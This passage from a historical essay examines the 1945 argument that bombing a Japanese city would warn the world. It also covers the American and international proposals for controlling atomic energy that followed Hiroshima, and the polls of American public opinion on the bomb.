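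The panel first recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might have them ready during the war. It also recommended inviting suggestions on how to cooperate so that the work improved international relations. Bohr had asked for something similar a year earlier, but the first test was now a month away.

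The recommendation had wide support. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant on atomic matters, told him in a memorandum on 26 June that many of the scientists wanted Stalin to be told about the bomb before it was used. According to Burr's summary of the memorandum, these included scientists who did not support the Franck Report. The Interim Committee had also discussed the idea favourably, because its members thought that postwar cooperation on atomic energy would need Soviet confidence.

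But Truman told Stalin less than the panel had advised. *The Manhattan Project* reports that on 21 June the Interim Committee decided Truman should mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the Americans were preparing to use a new kind of weapon on Japan. Truman only hinted at the bomb, and the cooperation the panel had in mind never came about. He and Stimson had already agreed on 6 June that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on what they called "quid pro quos", meaning settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

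The United States followed the panel's advice to use the bomb but not its advice to consult the allies first. This makes the panel's forecast hard to judge. If the bombing damaged Soviet trust, the panel's defenders can reply that the Soviets might have reacted differently if the Americans had told them about the weapon in advance and asked for their opinion. However, the four scientists did not make their support for military use conditional on consulting the allies.

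### Teller's letter to Szilard

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave much more of the reasoning. His friend Leo Szilard was seeking support for a petition, which in its final version opposed using the atomic bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) explained why he would do nothing. The copy of the letter in Oppenheimer's papers is dated 2 July and another copy is dated 4 July, both about two weeks before the Trinity test.

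Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought that the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely countries would use it in a real conflict, whatever agreements they had signed. In his view, the only hope of survival, a slim one, was to get rid of war, and people would do that only if they knew the facts about the bomb. He wrote that those facts "might help to convince everybody that the next war would be fatal", and that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing".

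That last step is the warning-shot argument, but Teller hedged it and gave no reason why people would learn more from an attack than from a well-publicised test. He spent more of the letter on secrecy. He thought scientists had no right to decide how to use the bomb merely because they had happened to build it, and that their job was to make the facts known so that the people as a whole could decide. But he expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation allowed. In practice that meant after the first attack, so the public would have no say in the attack that was supposed to inform it and could only influence the use of later bombs.

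Teller also had a different aim from the diplomats of 1946, who wanted to control atomic energy by treaty. He had written that "no agreements will help". If the bombing pushed governments into drawing up control plans, he was right that combat use would get people's attention, but he would still have expected the plans to fail.

Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter and wrote in a handwritten note that he believed they agreed, at least on the main points. This is Teller's impression of Oppenheimer's opinion. The note may have nothing to do with combat use as a warning, since Teller called secrecy and the limits of scientists' authority his main point.

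The letter is much better evidence of what Teller believed in July 1945 than his occasional claims in later life to have opposed the bombing. In his memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, he wrote that he could no longer really agree with the man who had written the letter. He had also come to think that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

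### Conant and Stimson

James Conant, who sat on the Interim Committee, is most closely linked to the warning-shot argument, but the evidence for his view is harder to date. His granddaughter Jennet Conant writes in her biography *Man of the Hour* that his main argument for combat use was the need to prove the bomb's "devastating strength" to the world. In her account, he thought nations would then see that war had become too destructive, and diplomats could use the bomb to win cooperation on outlawing its military use. Unlike Teller's argument, this one extends to international control.

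A few days after Trinity, and before Hiroshima, Conant and Vannevar Bush wrote to the Interim Committee that avoiding an arms race and future atomic wars "must be the prime objective of every sane man". This shows what Conant wanted, but not that he thought bombing a city would help to achieve it.

*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), published in *Harper's Magazine* that February, mentions Conant only as an adviser and a member of committees. It does not support a stronger version of the claim, in which Stimson reported in 1947 that Conant thought only actual use would awaken the world. If Stimson did pass on the remark elsewhere that year, he was recalling it about eighteen months after the bombing, when both men were defending what they had done.

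In the article, Stimson's own reason for using the bomb was to make Japan surrender. He wanted to give the emperor and his advisers a "tremendous shock". He explained that the Interim Committee had rejected warning Japan or demonstrating the bomb first because it might fail and there were too few to waste. The idea of a warning to the world appears only in his final paragraph, where he wrote that the bombs had "made it wholly clear that we must never have another war". He presented this as a lesson of the destruction, not as a reason he had recommended the bombing.

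Stimson's article was written to defend the decision. Conant had urged him to write it in reply to growing criticism, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. History News Network reports that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's wartime assistant, wrote most of it, and that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was one of the officials who edited the draft.

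Stimson quoted the panel's support for military use and italicized its last sentence, but left out its recommendation to inform the allies first. He also wrote that a memorandum, clearly the Franck Report, had "questioned using the bomb at all against the enemy". But Franck's group had left open the possibility of bombing Japan after a demonstration.

The article is more useful for the wartime papers that Stimson reproduced in it. In his diary for 15 March 1945, he recorded telling Roosevelt that they must settle postwar control "before the first projectile is used". In the memorandum he took to Truman on 25 April, he warned that the weapon might completely destroy modern civilisation and that no system of control so far considered would be adequate. Stimson believed this before anyone had exploded a bomb, which counts against the idea that people need to see a ruined city to be convinced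 of the danger. But he had spent years close to the project, and few members of the public could have done the same.

Conant still supported international control in February 1947, when he called for an agency to inspect uranium mines and direct the plants, according to The Harvard Crimson. He also asked Americans to avoid "hysterical reactions" from dwelling only on the devastating effects of atomic war. This request seems odd because he had reportedly wanted to prove the bomb's devastating strength to the world, but he may have found it easier to frighten people than to guide how they responded.

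### The argument as a set of premises

Nobody in 1945 wrote out the whole case for bombing a city as a warning. Put together from Compton, Teller and what Jennet Conant reports of her grandfather, it needs at least four premises:

1. People will not act on a danger that they know only from a description.
2. Visible harm will convince them, and a harmless explosion will not.
3. Once convinced, they will press their governments for control, or for an end to war, and the governments will respond.
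4. The attack will not turn other countries against the United States so much that it cancels the gain.

Franck and colleagues mainly denied the second and fourth premises. They thought that an explosion in front of witnesses would be convincing, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. They agreed that an informed public would push for control, writing that once Americans learned what the weapons could do, "one can be certain" that the public would support every attempt to make their use impossible.

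They would probably have rejected the first premise too, at least in this form. They described the rest of mankind as "unaware" of the danger, and people can't refuse to believe in a danger they have never heard of. The scientists themselves had only calculations, but they already lived with the vision of a Pearl Harbor a thousand times larger in every major American city.

Their best example was poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. They took public opposition to gas as a sign that Americans might also reject the atomic bomb. But armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and Jennet Conant describes a widespread repudiation of such weapons afterwards. So the example also supports the view that using the bomb on a city would help, since the revulsion came after people had seen what gas did.

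The effect of a demonstration would have depended largely on what it left behind. Yoshida and von Hippel consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, whose fireball would have peaked in brightness about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of that within about eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to see it, and it would have left no lasting evidence of what the bomb could destroy. A bomb on a forested mountainside near Tokyo would have felled and burned trees over an area about three kilometres across, which people could have visited and photographed. They think this might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the bombing of two distant cities did. They are less hopeful that sparing the cities would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of the weapons' effects did.

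The third premise is weakest outside the democracies. Teller wanted to put the facts before "the people as a whole", but the Soviet public had little means of pressing Stalin. The warning could work there only by frightening the leaders themselves, who might then prefer a bomb of their own to an agreement.

Some senior officials shared part of Franck's worry about the fourth premise. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, warned on 29 May of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb. A week later Stimson told Truman he worried that the bombing of cities was hurting America's reputation. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, wanted to warn Japan first so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation".

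The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, argued that Franck's committee and Truman's government both expected the attack to shock the Russians but drew opposite conclusions. Franck's group counted a "wave of horror and repulsion" among the harms of using the bomb, while Teller's reasoning depended on people being horrified. Both could have been right, because some people might be horrified by atomic war and others by the country that had started it.

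The supporters of using the bomb as a warning also underestimated how many people it would kill. Early reports put the casualties at Hiroshima as high as 200,000, which Jennet Conant notes was ten times the figure Oppenheimer had given the Interim Committee. Even the low postwar estimate, 70,000 dead, is more than three times his figure.

### What would have proved either side wrong

The disagreement was partly about facts, so each side can be asked what evidence should have changed its mind.

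| Claim | Who relied on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless explosion would not convince people | Supporters of use as a warning | People who learn of the bomb only from a test press for control just as hard |
| The sight of a ruined city turns people against war | Supporters of use as a warning | People see the reports and photographs and mostly want more bombs, or lose interest |
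| A convinced public can move its government | Both sides | The public asks for control and the government refuses or offers terms that cannot succeed |
| A surprise attack destroys the trust needed for an agreement | Franck and colleagues | Other governments negotiate much as before and refuse for reasons unrelated to the attack |

The first claim never had a direct test, and the nearest substitute is the insiders, who knew about Trinity three weeks before Hiroshima.

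Conant was one of these scientists, and his granddaughter describes a foreboding that had been growing since the Trinity test. In September 1945 he summoned Harvard's chief librarian and proposed microfilming the record of civilisation and burying ten copies around the country, in case an atomic war destroyed the originals. The librarian estimated that each set would contain 500,000 volumes and 250 million pages. Conant had known about the bomb for years and had apparently made no such proposal before, so Hiroshima may have made the danger real to him in a way that Trinity had not. Secrecy may also explain the timing, since he could hardly have discussed the plan with a librarian before the bomb was public.

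## Which control proposals existed before Hiroshima, and what did the bombing add?

In September 1944, James Conant and Vannevar Bush wrote a plan for international inspection of atomic work, and Truman heard a similar plan in June 1945. But before August 1945, only people with clearance could discuss such a plan, and no government had proposed one to the Soviet Union. Within six months of Hiroshima, the United Nations had set up a commission to draft one.

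### The plans written in secret

Bush had talked to Roosevelt about "after-war control" as early as October 1941, but nothing came of it, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. He returned to the subject after a White House meeting on 22 September 1944 left him suspecting that Roosevelt meant to share the bomb only with Britain and use it to police the world. Three days later he told Stimson that the president "had thought the matter only part way through", as he recounted in a note to Conant that Atomic Archive reproduces. Stimson urged Bush and Conant to write down their own view.

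Bush and Conant finished their memorandum on 30 September. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and raised the possibility of far more powerful hydrogen bombs. They wanted every country to exchange scientific information freely through an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Only manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Zaidi and Dafoe found no other concrete suggestions for control in the memorandum.

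Few people seem to have read it. Stimson did, but neither he nor Bush sent it to Roosevelt, who died the following April. The copy Burr published comes from the files of Stimson's assistants.

In October Bush and Conant found a way to try out the idea without mentioning the bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, describes their scheme, in which biologists from all countries would share their work through an international body and meet regularly at conferences on epidemics. If one country was preparing germ weapons on a large scale, the others would have a fair chance of noticing. Bush told Conant that he thought of it as "an entering wedge". Wellerstein finds the scheme too optimistic, because a government could run a separate secret programme or send scientists who were willing to lie.

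Stimson took the warning to Truman on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman became president. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) predicted that scientists would find easier and cheaper methods, so that small nations or even groups might one day build a bomb in secret. He wrote that control would require "thorough-going rights of inspection". He had no plan to offer, but he told Truman he was setting up a committee to recommend one.

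The members of the Interim Committee disagreed. On 31 May Oppenheimer suggested that countries exchange information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. General Marshall wanted to invite two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test, according to the Nuclear Museum. James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state, preferred to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The committee tentatively decided to stay ahead while seeking an agreement.

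Stimson outlined a control plan to Truman on 6 June. Every country would make its atomic work public, and an international committee with full power to inspect would verify this. The United States would reveal no secrets until this system existed. If the Soviet Union refused to join, Stimson thought, the United States could build up enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless.

Truman had therefore heard the case for openness and inspection two months before Hiroshima, but no proposal for an international body to own the plants or for the United States to give up its bombs, the first of which was not ready until July.

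Stimson then lost confidence in his outline. At the Potsdam conference, where he dealt with Soviet officials in person, he wrote to Truman that no control body could work if it had to rely on a police state. He advised going slowly and considering how the United States might use its monopoly to change the Soviet system. The Department of Energy suggests that Truman and Byrnes were following this advice when they decided to tell Stalin as little as possible.

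### From the bombing to the United Nations

In June, the four scientists on the Scientific Panel had endorsed military use of the bomb and disclaimed any special competence in politics. They wrote to Stimson again on 17 August, two days after Japan announced its surrender. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, made an unsolicited "unanimous and urgent recommendation" that the government make whatever international arrangements it needed to prevent future wars. On 19 July, before the bombing, the Interim Committee (1945) had discussed asking them for a study of future atomic research. They sent their political conclusions before the technical report.

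Stimson went further on 11 September. In his covering letter he took back his advice from Potsdam, because he had decided that the bomb could not be used to pressure the Soviet Union into changing its system. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stop making and improving bombs. The United States would lock away the ones it had, and none of the three would use a bomb unless the other two agreed. He cared most that the offer come directly from the United States, with British backing, because he thought the Soviet government would not take a conference of small nations seriously. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

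Truman seemed sympathetic at first and had Stimson present the case to the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson told the meeting that "the secret will give itself away". Six people, including Dean Acheson, agreed with him outright, and three were opposed. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, compared sharing the bomb to scrapping the navy before Pearl Harbor, and Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted to keep carrying "a big stick". Truman pointed out that they were discussing only scientific knowledge, not industrial methods.

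The public heard a cruder version of Stimson's proposal. Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a newspaper report from three days later, described a plan to give Russia the secret, backed by Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. It added that the Army and Navy wanted to tell nobody until someone discovered "an antidote". But Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon, as his successor, Robert Patterson, reminded Truman in a memorandum supporting the proposal.

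Acheson also wrote to Truman. According to the summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he thought secrecy was futile and warned that the Soviet Union might react badly to joint development by the United States, Britain and Canada. He recommended approaching Moscow soon and sending Congress a message explaining why.

In his message to Congress on 3 October, Truman mostly asked for a law to govern atomic energy at home (Truman Library, 1945). The part on international control owes a lot to Stimson, who had called the bomb "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts". Truman called atomic energy "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas". But he changed the method by proposing talks with Britain and Canada and "then with other nations", and he did not mention the Soviet Union.

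Truman had some reason to start with the British. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain had promised not to give anyone else information about the bomb without each other's consent. Stimson had also wanted to consult the British first, but he had meant a private conversation before an approach to Moscow, whereas Truman was publicly announcing a meeting of Western powers.

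Bush gave Byrnes a fuller plan in early November, which Zaidi and Dafoe identify as the first to emphasise control in stages. Countries would begin by exchanging basic science, then accept inspection while sharing more and more about their materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In a second memorandum, *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves asked "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime". They tentatively proposed to keep making at least the explosive material, which might later fuel power stations.

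On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued their declaration (Truman Library 1945). They asked for a UN commission to draft proposals for exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect countries that complied. The commission would work in stages, finishing each one before starting the next. This procedure was nearly the reverse of Stimson's, since the Soviet Union would first see the proposal after three Western governments had agreed on it, and would then have to discuss it in a large international body.

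Byrnes still needed Soviet support. He planned to announce on 7 December that the foreign ministers would discuss atomic control in Moscow, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*. Two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, revised Bush's plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, and Byrnes took this version to Moscow. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) records that Byrnes, meeting at the Kremlin on 23 December with Conant present, accepted a Soviet suggestion that the commission report to the Security Council. The General Assembly created the commission a month later in its first resolution and gave it the four tasks from the November declaration.

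### The reasons officials gave

None of the papers in this table names Hiroshima or Nagasaki or refers to the Japanese dead. If the ruined cities had persuaded officials to seek control, one might expect their papers to mention them.

| Document | Main dangers | Closest reference to the destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel's letter, 17 August | Stronger weapons, no adequate defence and no assured American lead | "The most terrible destruction", from which a lead might not protect the United States |
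| Stimson's memorandum, 11 September | A secret arms race with a distrustful Soviet Union | The world credits the bomb's use to American initiative and industry |
| Notes of the cabinet debate, 21 September | The secret will get out anyway | None |
| Patterson's memorandum, after the debate | Soviet bombs within 4 to 20 years, and a later war that could end civilisation | None |
| Truman's message, 3 October | Other countries catching up, and "a desperate armament race" | The bomb shortened the war and saved Allied soldiers |
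| Three-power declaration, 15 November | No adequate defence and no possible monopoly | "The terrible realities of the application of science to destruction" |

The most common reason given for international control was the coming loss of the American monopoly. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, called this a fact "of the most fundamental importance" that should guide American policy. His other reason was the scientists' warning that atomic war "may well mean the end of civilization", but they meant war with the bombs that an arms race would produce. Bush and Conant had given much the same reasons in 1944.

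Stimson did mention the use of the bomb, but as an aid to bargaining. He called the world's recognition of the American achievement "a most potent lever" for getting the Soviet government to accept the proposals. He also feared that distrust would grow if the United States kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Both remarks are about American power, which a test could also have shown.

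The November declaration contains the line that best supports the view that the destruction enabled control. Truman and the two prime ministers wrote that, faced with those "terrible realities", every nation would realise "more urgently than before" the need to abolish war. This is close to Teller's argument of July 1945. But the line comes in the last paragraph, after the case for a commission, and the three leaders used it to ask for support for the United Nations in general.

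The lack of any mention of the cities is only moderate evidence that they did not matter. The cabinet notes give most speakers a sentence or two, so someone may have mentioned Hiroshima without it being recorded. Stimson had recommended the attack and Truman had approved it, so neither had much reason to dwell on its victims in an official paper. *Time*'s *International Heads Up* described a similar awkwardness among diplomats that autumn, who in private would begin, "Of course, the world knows that the U.S. would never", and then trail off into mumbles. People who found the bombing too embarrassing to discuss may still have been thinking about it.

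American bombers had burned dozens of Japanese cities with ordinary weapons before Hiroshima, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments did not seriously discuss such radical controls for any other weapon in the 1940s. The destruction of cities was therefore not enough to produce a plan like this. Officials also had to believe that the weapon was new, that nobody could defend against it and that other countries would soon have it.

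### Separating the news from the killing

Acheson's first reaction shows how hard it is to separate the effect of revealing the bomb from the effect of the destruction. "The news of the atomic bomb is the most frightening yet," he wrote, adding that without an organisation of the great powers "we shall be gone geese for fair" (*Sharing the Atom Bomb*, 2020). He may have been frightened by the weapon, by what it had done to a city, or by both. The war also ended nine days after the attack, which gave officials time to think about other things and made wartime secrecy harder to justify.

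The people who knew about the Trinity test did not become more supportive of international control in the three weeks before Hiroshima. The Department of Energy reports that the test raised Truman's confidence and hardened his attitude to the Soviet Union. Stimson became cautious about sharing the bomb at Potsdam, just after the test, and later called it "a badly needed 'equalizer'".

Stimson changed his mind again in the five weeks after Hiroshima. This is probably the best evidence in the official papers that the destruction moved an insider towards control, but the reasons he gave don't support that explanation. He said Soviet leaders would resent any demand for internal reform, which he could have concluded from his time at Potsdam. He was also returning to an older view, since he had told Roosevelt in March that they must settle the question of control before using the bomb.

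Something similar is true of the Scientific Panel. Its members were much bolder in August, after the bombing, than they had been in June. However, their reasons were technical, and by then they no longer had to weigh their advice against the lives of soldiers waiting to invade Japan.

### If the United States had only demonstrated the bomb

If the United States had exploded a bomb on an empty island in front of foreign witnesses, as the Franck Report proposed, and never used one on a city, every danger in the table would have been just as real. Officials could have written nearly the same memoranda, and the scientists could have started campaigning as soon as the bomb became public knowledge.

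It is less clear that anyone would have acted on them so quickly. Few voters or members of Congress would have seen the explosion, and a description of a fireball would have competed with news of the war. American leaders might also have reacted as they did to Trinity, a successful test without victims that made them firmer with Moscow. One important difference is that the United States would have accompanied a public demonstration with an offer of control.

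This history also depends on Japan surrendering. If Japan had fought on after the demonstration, Truman would have faced great pressure to use the next bomb on a city, and the Franck Report itself allowed for that. If Japan had surrendered because of the demonstration, Americans might have concluded that the bomb could win wars without killing anyone, a good reason to keep it.

### If the war had ended before the bomb was ready

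It is hard to imagine the government choosing not to use the bomb while the war continued. Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest not using it between 1941 and 1945. Roosevelt did ask Bush in 1944 whether a threat might be enough, but only in passing. It is more plausible that the bomb would have gone unused because Japan surrendered in June or July for other reasons.

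The bomb would probably have become public soon even if it had not been used on Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in September 1944 that the government would need to release selected information, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Stimson's April memorandum described the future Interim Committee as preparing for the time when secrecy was "no longer in full effect". Truman's message to Congress also gave practical reasons for legislation, and these did not depend on the bombing. The government owned two enormous plants that its wartime powers no longer clearly covered, and scientists were leaving because they did not know what would happen to the project. Congress could hardly have passed an atomic energy law without learning about the bomb.

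Even without the bombing, there would very likely have been a debate about control. Germ weapons offer some evidence of how far it might have gone. In 1944 Bush and Conant proposed much the same remedy for them as for the bomb, an international exchange of information that would make secret work hard to hide. Americans had no experience of a germ attack on a city, and nothing comparable to the atomic commission followed in 1946. This gives some support to the view that the attack on Hiroshima turned a written proposal for control into diplomacy. But the comparison is loose, because germ weapons were unproven and nobody thought they had just ended a world war. A successful atomic test, even without an attack, would have been much harder to ignore than germ weapons were.

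My reading would be different if the proposals had changed more after August.

The later plans added stages, a loosely defined point for giving up the bombs and, in March 1946, international ownership of the dangerous plants. But these additions dealt with practical problems, such as what to do with existing bombs and how inspectors could tell a power project from a weapons project. Officials would have faced the same problems after a demonstration or a peacetime announcement, once they tried to turn the June 1945 outline into a treaty.

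### Broad support for different reasons

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". This was already partly true of support in the cabinet debate. Wallace wanted a broad line of peace and thought nobody could restrain science. Abe Fortas, from the Interior Department, argued that protecting the secret would hold back the industrial use of atomic energy. Robert Hannegan, the postmaster general, simply respected Stimson's judgement. J. A. Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months, and John Snyder, who sided with Krug, thought the issue might be a way to test how far the United States could rely on other countries. All five could be counted on Stimson's side, but they would not have supported the same treaty.

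Byrnes is the clearest case of someone who came to support international control out of disappointment with the bomb. In October he was still dismissive and, according to a State Department record, told colleagues that Oppenheimer did not know the facts about international affairs. By December he had adopted a modified form of Bush's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, explain that he had realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. If so, he changed his mind because the bomb had failed to frighten anyone into concessions, rather than because the destruction had moved him.

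Baruch's motives were mixed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have wanted to be seen as the author of the American plan rather than as a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He may also have wanted to protect private companies and to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. By contrast, they find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work.

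This mix of motives helped the proposal become official policy, since believers in international control alone could not have won over the cabinet or the State Department. It also made the policy easy to abandon. People who backed control to test Soviet intentions, or because threats had not worked, had little reason to continue once the talks went badly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

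## How did the American public, Congress and military respond?

Most Americans approved of the bombing and wanted to keep the bomb secret, but they also liked the idea of an international ban on atomic weapons. Congress wrote secrecy into law in August 1946. A ban would have required an agreement with the Soviet Union, and fewer and fewer Americans expected the Soviets to cooperate.

### What the polls found

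In a Gallup poll taken between 10 and 15 August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved (Gallup, 2005).

A *Fortune* survey published that November, reprinted in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), offered people more choices. Just over half (53.5%) would have dropped two bombs on cities, as the United States had done. Another 22.7% would have dropped many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. Only 13.8% would have started with an unpopulated area, and 4.5% would not have used the bomb at all. About 53% thought Japan would have held out for six months or longer without the bomb, which helps explain the approval.

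The table below shows what people wanted to do next. The 1945 figures come from Jackson and are dated by when the pollsters released them. The later figures come from Graham's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Failure* (1989), which draws on more than 500 surveys.

| Date | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1945 | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the United States keep it? | UN 17%, United States 71% |
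| 27 October 1945 | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Can keep it 22%, others will develop bombs 65% |
| 27 October 1945 | Does the bomb make another world war more or less likely? | More 18%, less 47%, no difference 20% |
| 24 November 1945 | Is it safer to rely on making the best bombs, or on a world organization that stops every country from using them? | Best bombs 43%, world organization 48% |
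| 8 December 1945 | In another world war, would atomic bombs be likely to kill most of the world's city people? | Real danger 83%, slight danger 10%, no danger 3% |
| March 1946 | Should the world organization pass and enforce a law against making atomic bombs? | Should 72% |
| October 1946 | Who should control the secret? | UN 18%, United States 75% |
| February 1947 | Would you favour international control if UN inspectors checked every country, including this one? | Favour 67%, oppose 19% |
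| February 1947 | Would you favour it if the United States had to destroy all its bombs? | Favour 39%, oppose 49% |

In October 1945 nearly 70% also believed that atomic weapons should never be used again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*

These were mostly answers to questions people would not have raised themselves. When Gallup asked that month what the country's most important problem would be in the coming year, 42% named jobs, 32% named strikes and only 2% named control of the atomic bomb.

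### How people combined these views

In October, Gallup asked the same people whether to keep the secret of the bomb and whether other nations would develop bombs anyway. Since 71% wanted to keep the secret and 65% expected other nations to develop bombs, at least 36% must have held both views.

Eberhart (1947) is the best guide to how the public responded, because it draws on long interviews from June and August 1946. About 98% of the people interviewed had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, but most of them thought this meant handing the secret to foreign countries. Their opposition was therefore not a considered rejection of inspection or a ban, both of which were popular in other polls.

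Some of these combinations of opinions made sense. A person could think the bomb made war less likely because everyone feared it, and also that a war would now kill most people in cities. Someone who believed the bomb had ended the war could approve of Hiroshima and still hope nobody would ever use the bomb again. Keeping the secret could seem worthwhile even if it only delayed other countries by a few years.

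Other combinations of beliefs were harder to defend. Many people told Eberhart's interviewers that the bomb would keep the peace because other countries feared it, then predicted that those countries would soon have bombs too. They had accepted the prediction without changing their other views. More than a third had such faith in American science that they expected the United States to find a defence before anyone else could build a bomb. Most also saw no threat in the American monopoly, since they were sure their country would never start a war, and very few considered how the monopoly might look from abroad.

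### Did public opinion push Truman into talks?

Graham argues that it did. In his account, most of Truman's cabinet opposed international control and no lobby had much influence on it, so the main pressure came from the British government and from voters. He found that Secretary of State Byrnes personally ordered a confidential poll in December 1945, which the pollsters finished within 24 hours. Graham thinks the poll strengthened Byrnes's growing support for control.

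Graham's argument has two weaknesses. Opposition at the cabinet meeting of 21 September was less solid than he supposes, since more people supported Stimson's proposal than opposed it. Also, the polls he cites for strong public support date from December 1945 and March 1946, after Truman had told Congress in October that he would open talks. Public opinion may have made it harder for Truman to back out, but these polls can't show that it led him to start.

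There is better evidence that public opinion limited what Truman could offer. At its September meeting, the cabinet discussed poll results on sharing the secret, and Truman later wrote that handing over the bomb had never been a matter for discussion. Opponents of international control told the press that its supporters wanted to give the secret away, and the supporters then had to spend their time denying it.

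Baruch followed the polls more closely than his critics did. When a member of his delegation suggested ending the UN talks, Baruch refused, saying they had to continue until the public had "come to the opinion we have". In the autumn of 1946, the polls showed more support for making bombs and more criticism of the Soviet Union. Baruch then got permission to bring the talks to a vote before the end of the year. Graham's evidence suggests that public opinion helped to keep the negotiations going, but partly because Baruch wanted Americans to blame Moscow when they failed.

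### The scientists' campaign of fear

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought the public was not frightened enough. The chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 that he was writing to frighten them. Einstein, speaking for the physicists at a Nobel anniversary dinner in December 1945, warned of "unspeakable disaster" and said there was "no time left for petty bargaining".

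Leo Szilard told a Senate committee on 10 December that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an arms race (Leviero, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). He estimated that Americans would need ten years and $20 billion a year to move their industries and people out of the big cities, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. An earlier witness had suggested that an atomic war might kill 40 million Americans. Szilard thought people should take this seriously even if it sounded like Jules Verne, since Hiroshima would once have sounded like H. G. Wells.

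Former Manhattan Project workers and other physicists founded the Federation of American Scientists. In 1946 it released a book and a short film, both called *One World or None*, which argued that the world needed a single government to "abolish war", according to the New Statesman (2025). Seventeen scientists, generals and other writers contributed to the book, which cost a dollar. Time's reviewer called it a "calm, hair-raising warning" and wrote that it had jolted Americans who had almost forgotten the bomb or considered it just another weapon.

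These warnings were about what would happen to American cities. Hiroshima served mainly as proof that it could happen.

Conant worried about frightening the public too much. He compared the public to a diabetic whose doctor must scare him enough to keep to his diet, but not so much that he despairs and overeats (American Heritage, *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*, 2026).

Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), concluded that much of it backfired, because fear made people more willing to accept American nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. Lawrence Wittner, whose 1993 history is also called *One World or None*, gives the movement more credit for pushing governments towards control and making them warier of using the bomb. But he agrees that it didn't achieve world government or disarmament.

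The 1946 interviews suggest a simpler difficulty. Half the people Eberhart describes said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. One in seven of the unworried gave a reason to think they were safe from it, such as the American monopoly or the hope of a defence. Most of the others accepted that the bomb was dangerous but saw nothing they could do about it. "I let the government worry about it," one person said. Another compared living with the bomb to living in a country with earthquakes, and some took comfort in thinking that an atomic bomb could not kill them "any deader" than a bullet.

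So the scientists had largely succeeded in telling people how powerful the bomb was, but had done much less to persuade them that an ordinary person could affect what happened next. World government was a remote goal for people who did not know what the United Nations did. Boyer's explanation may fit the years after the Soviet test better than 1946, when most people were not very frightened.

Eberhart expected "a threatening incident involving the bomb" to cause a strong public reaction. She thought Hiroshima had convinced Americans of the bomb's power without making the danger feel close to them.

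### How much of the destruction Americans saw

Within a week of the bombing, Americans could read that a single bomb had destroyed a city, but they learned much less about what it had done to the people there. American occupation authorities censored the Japanese press, and the US government held back film of the injured for many years.

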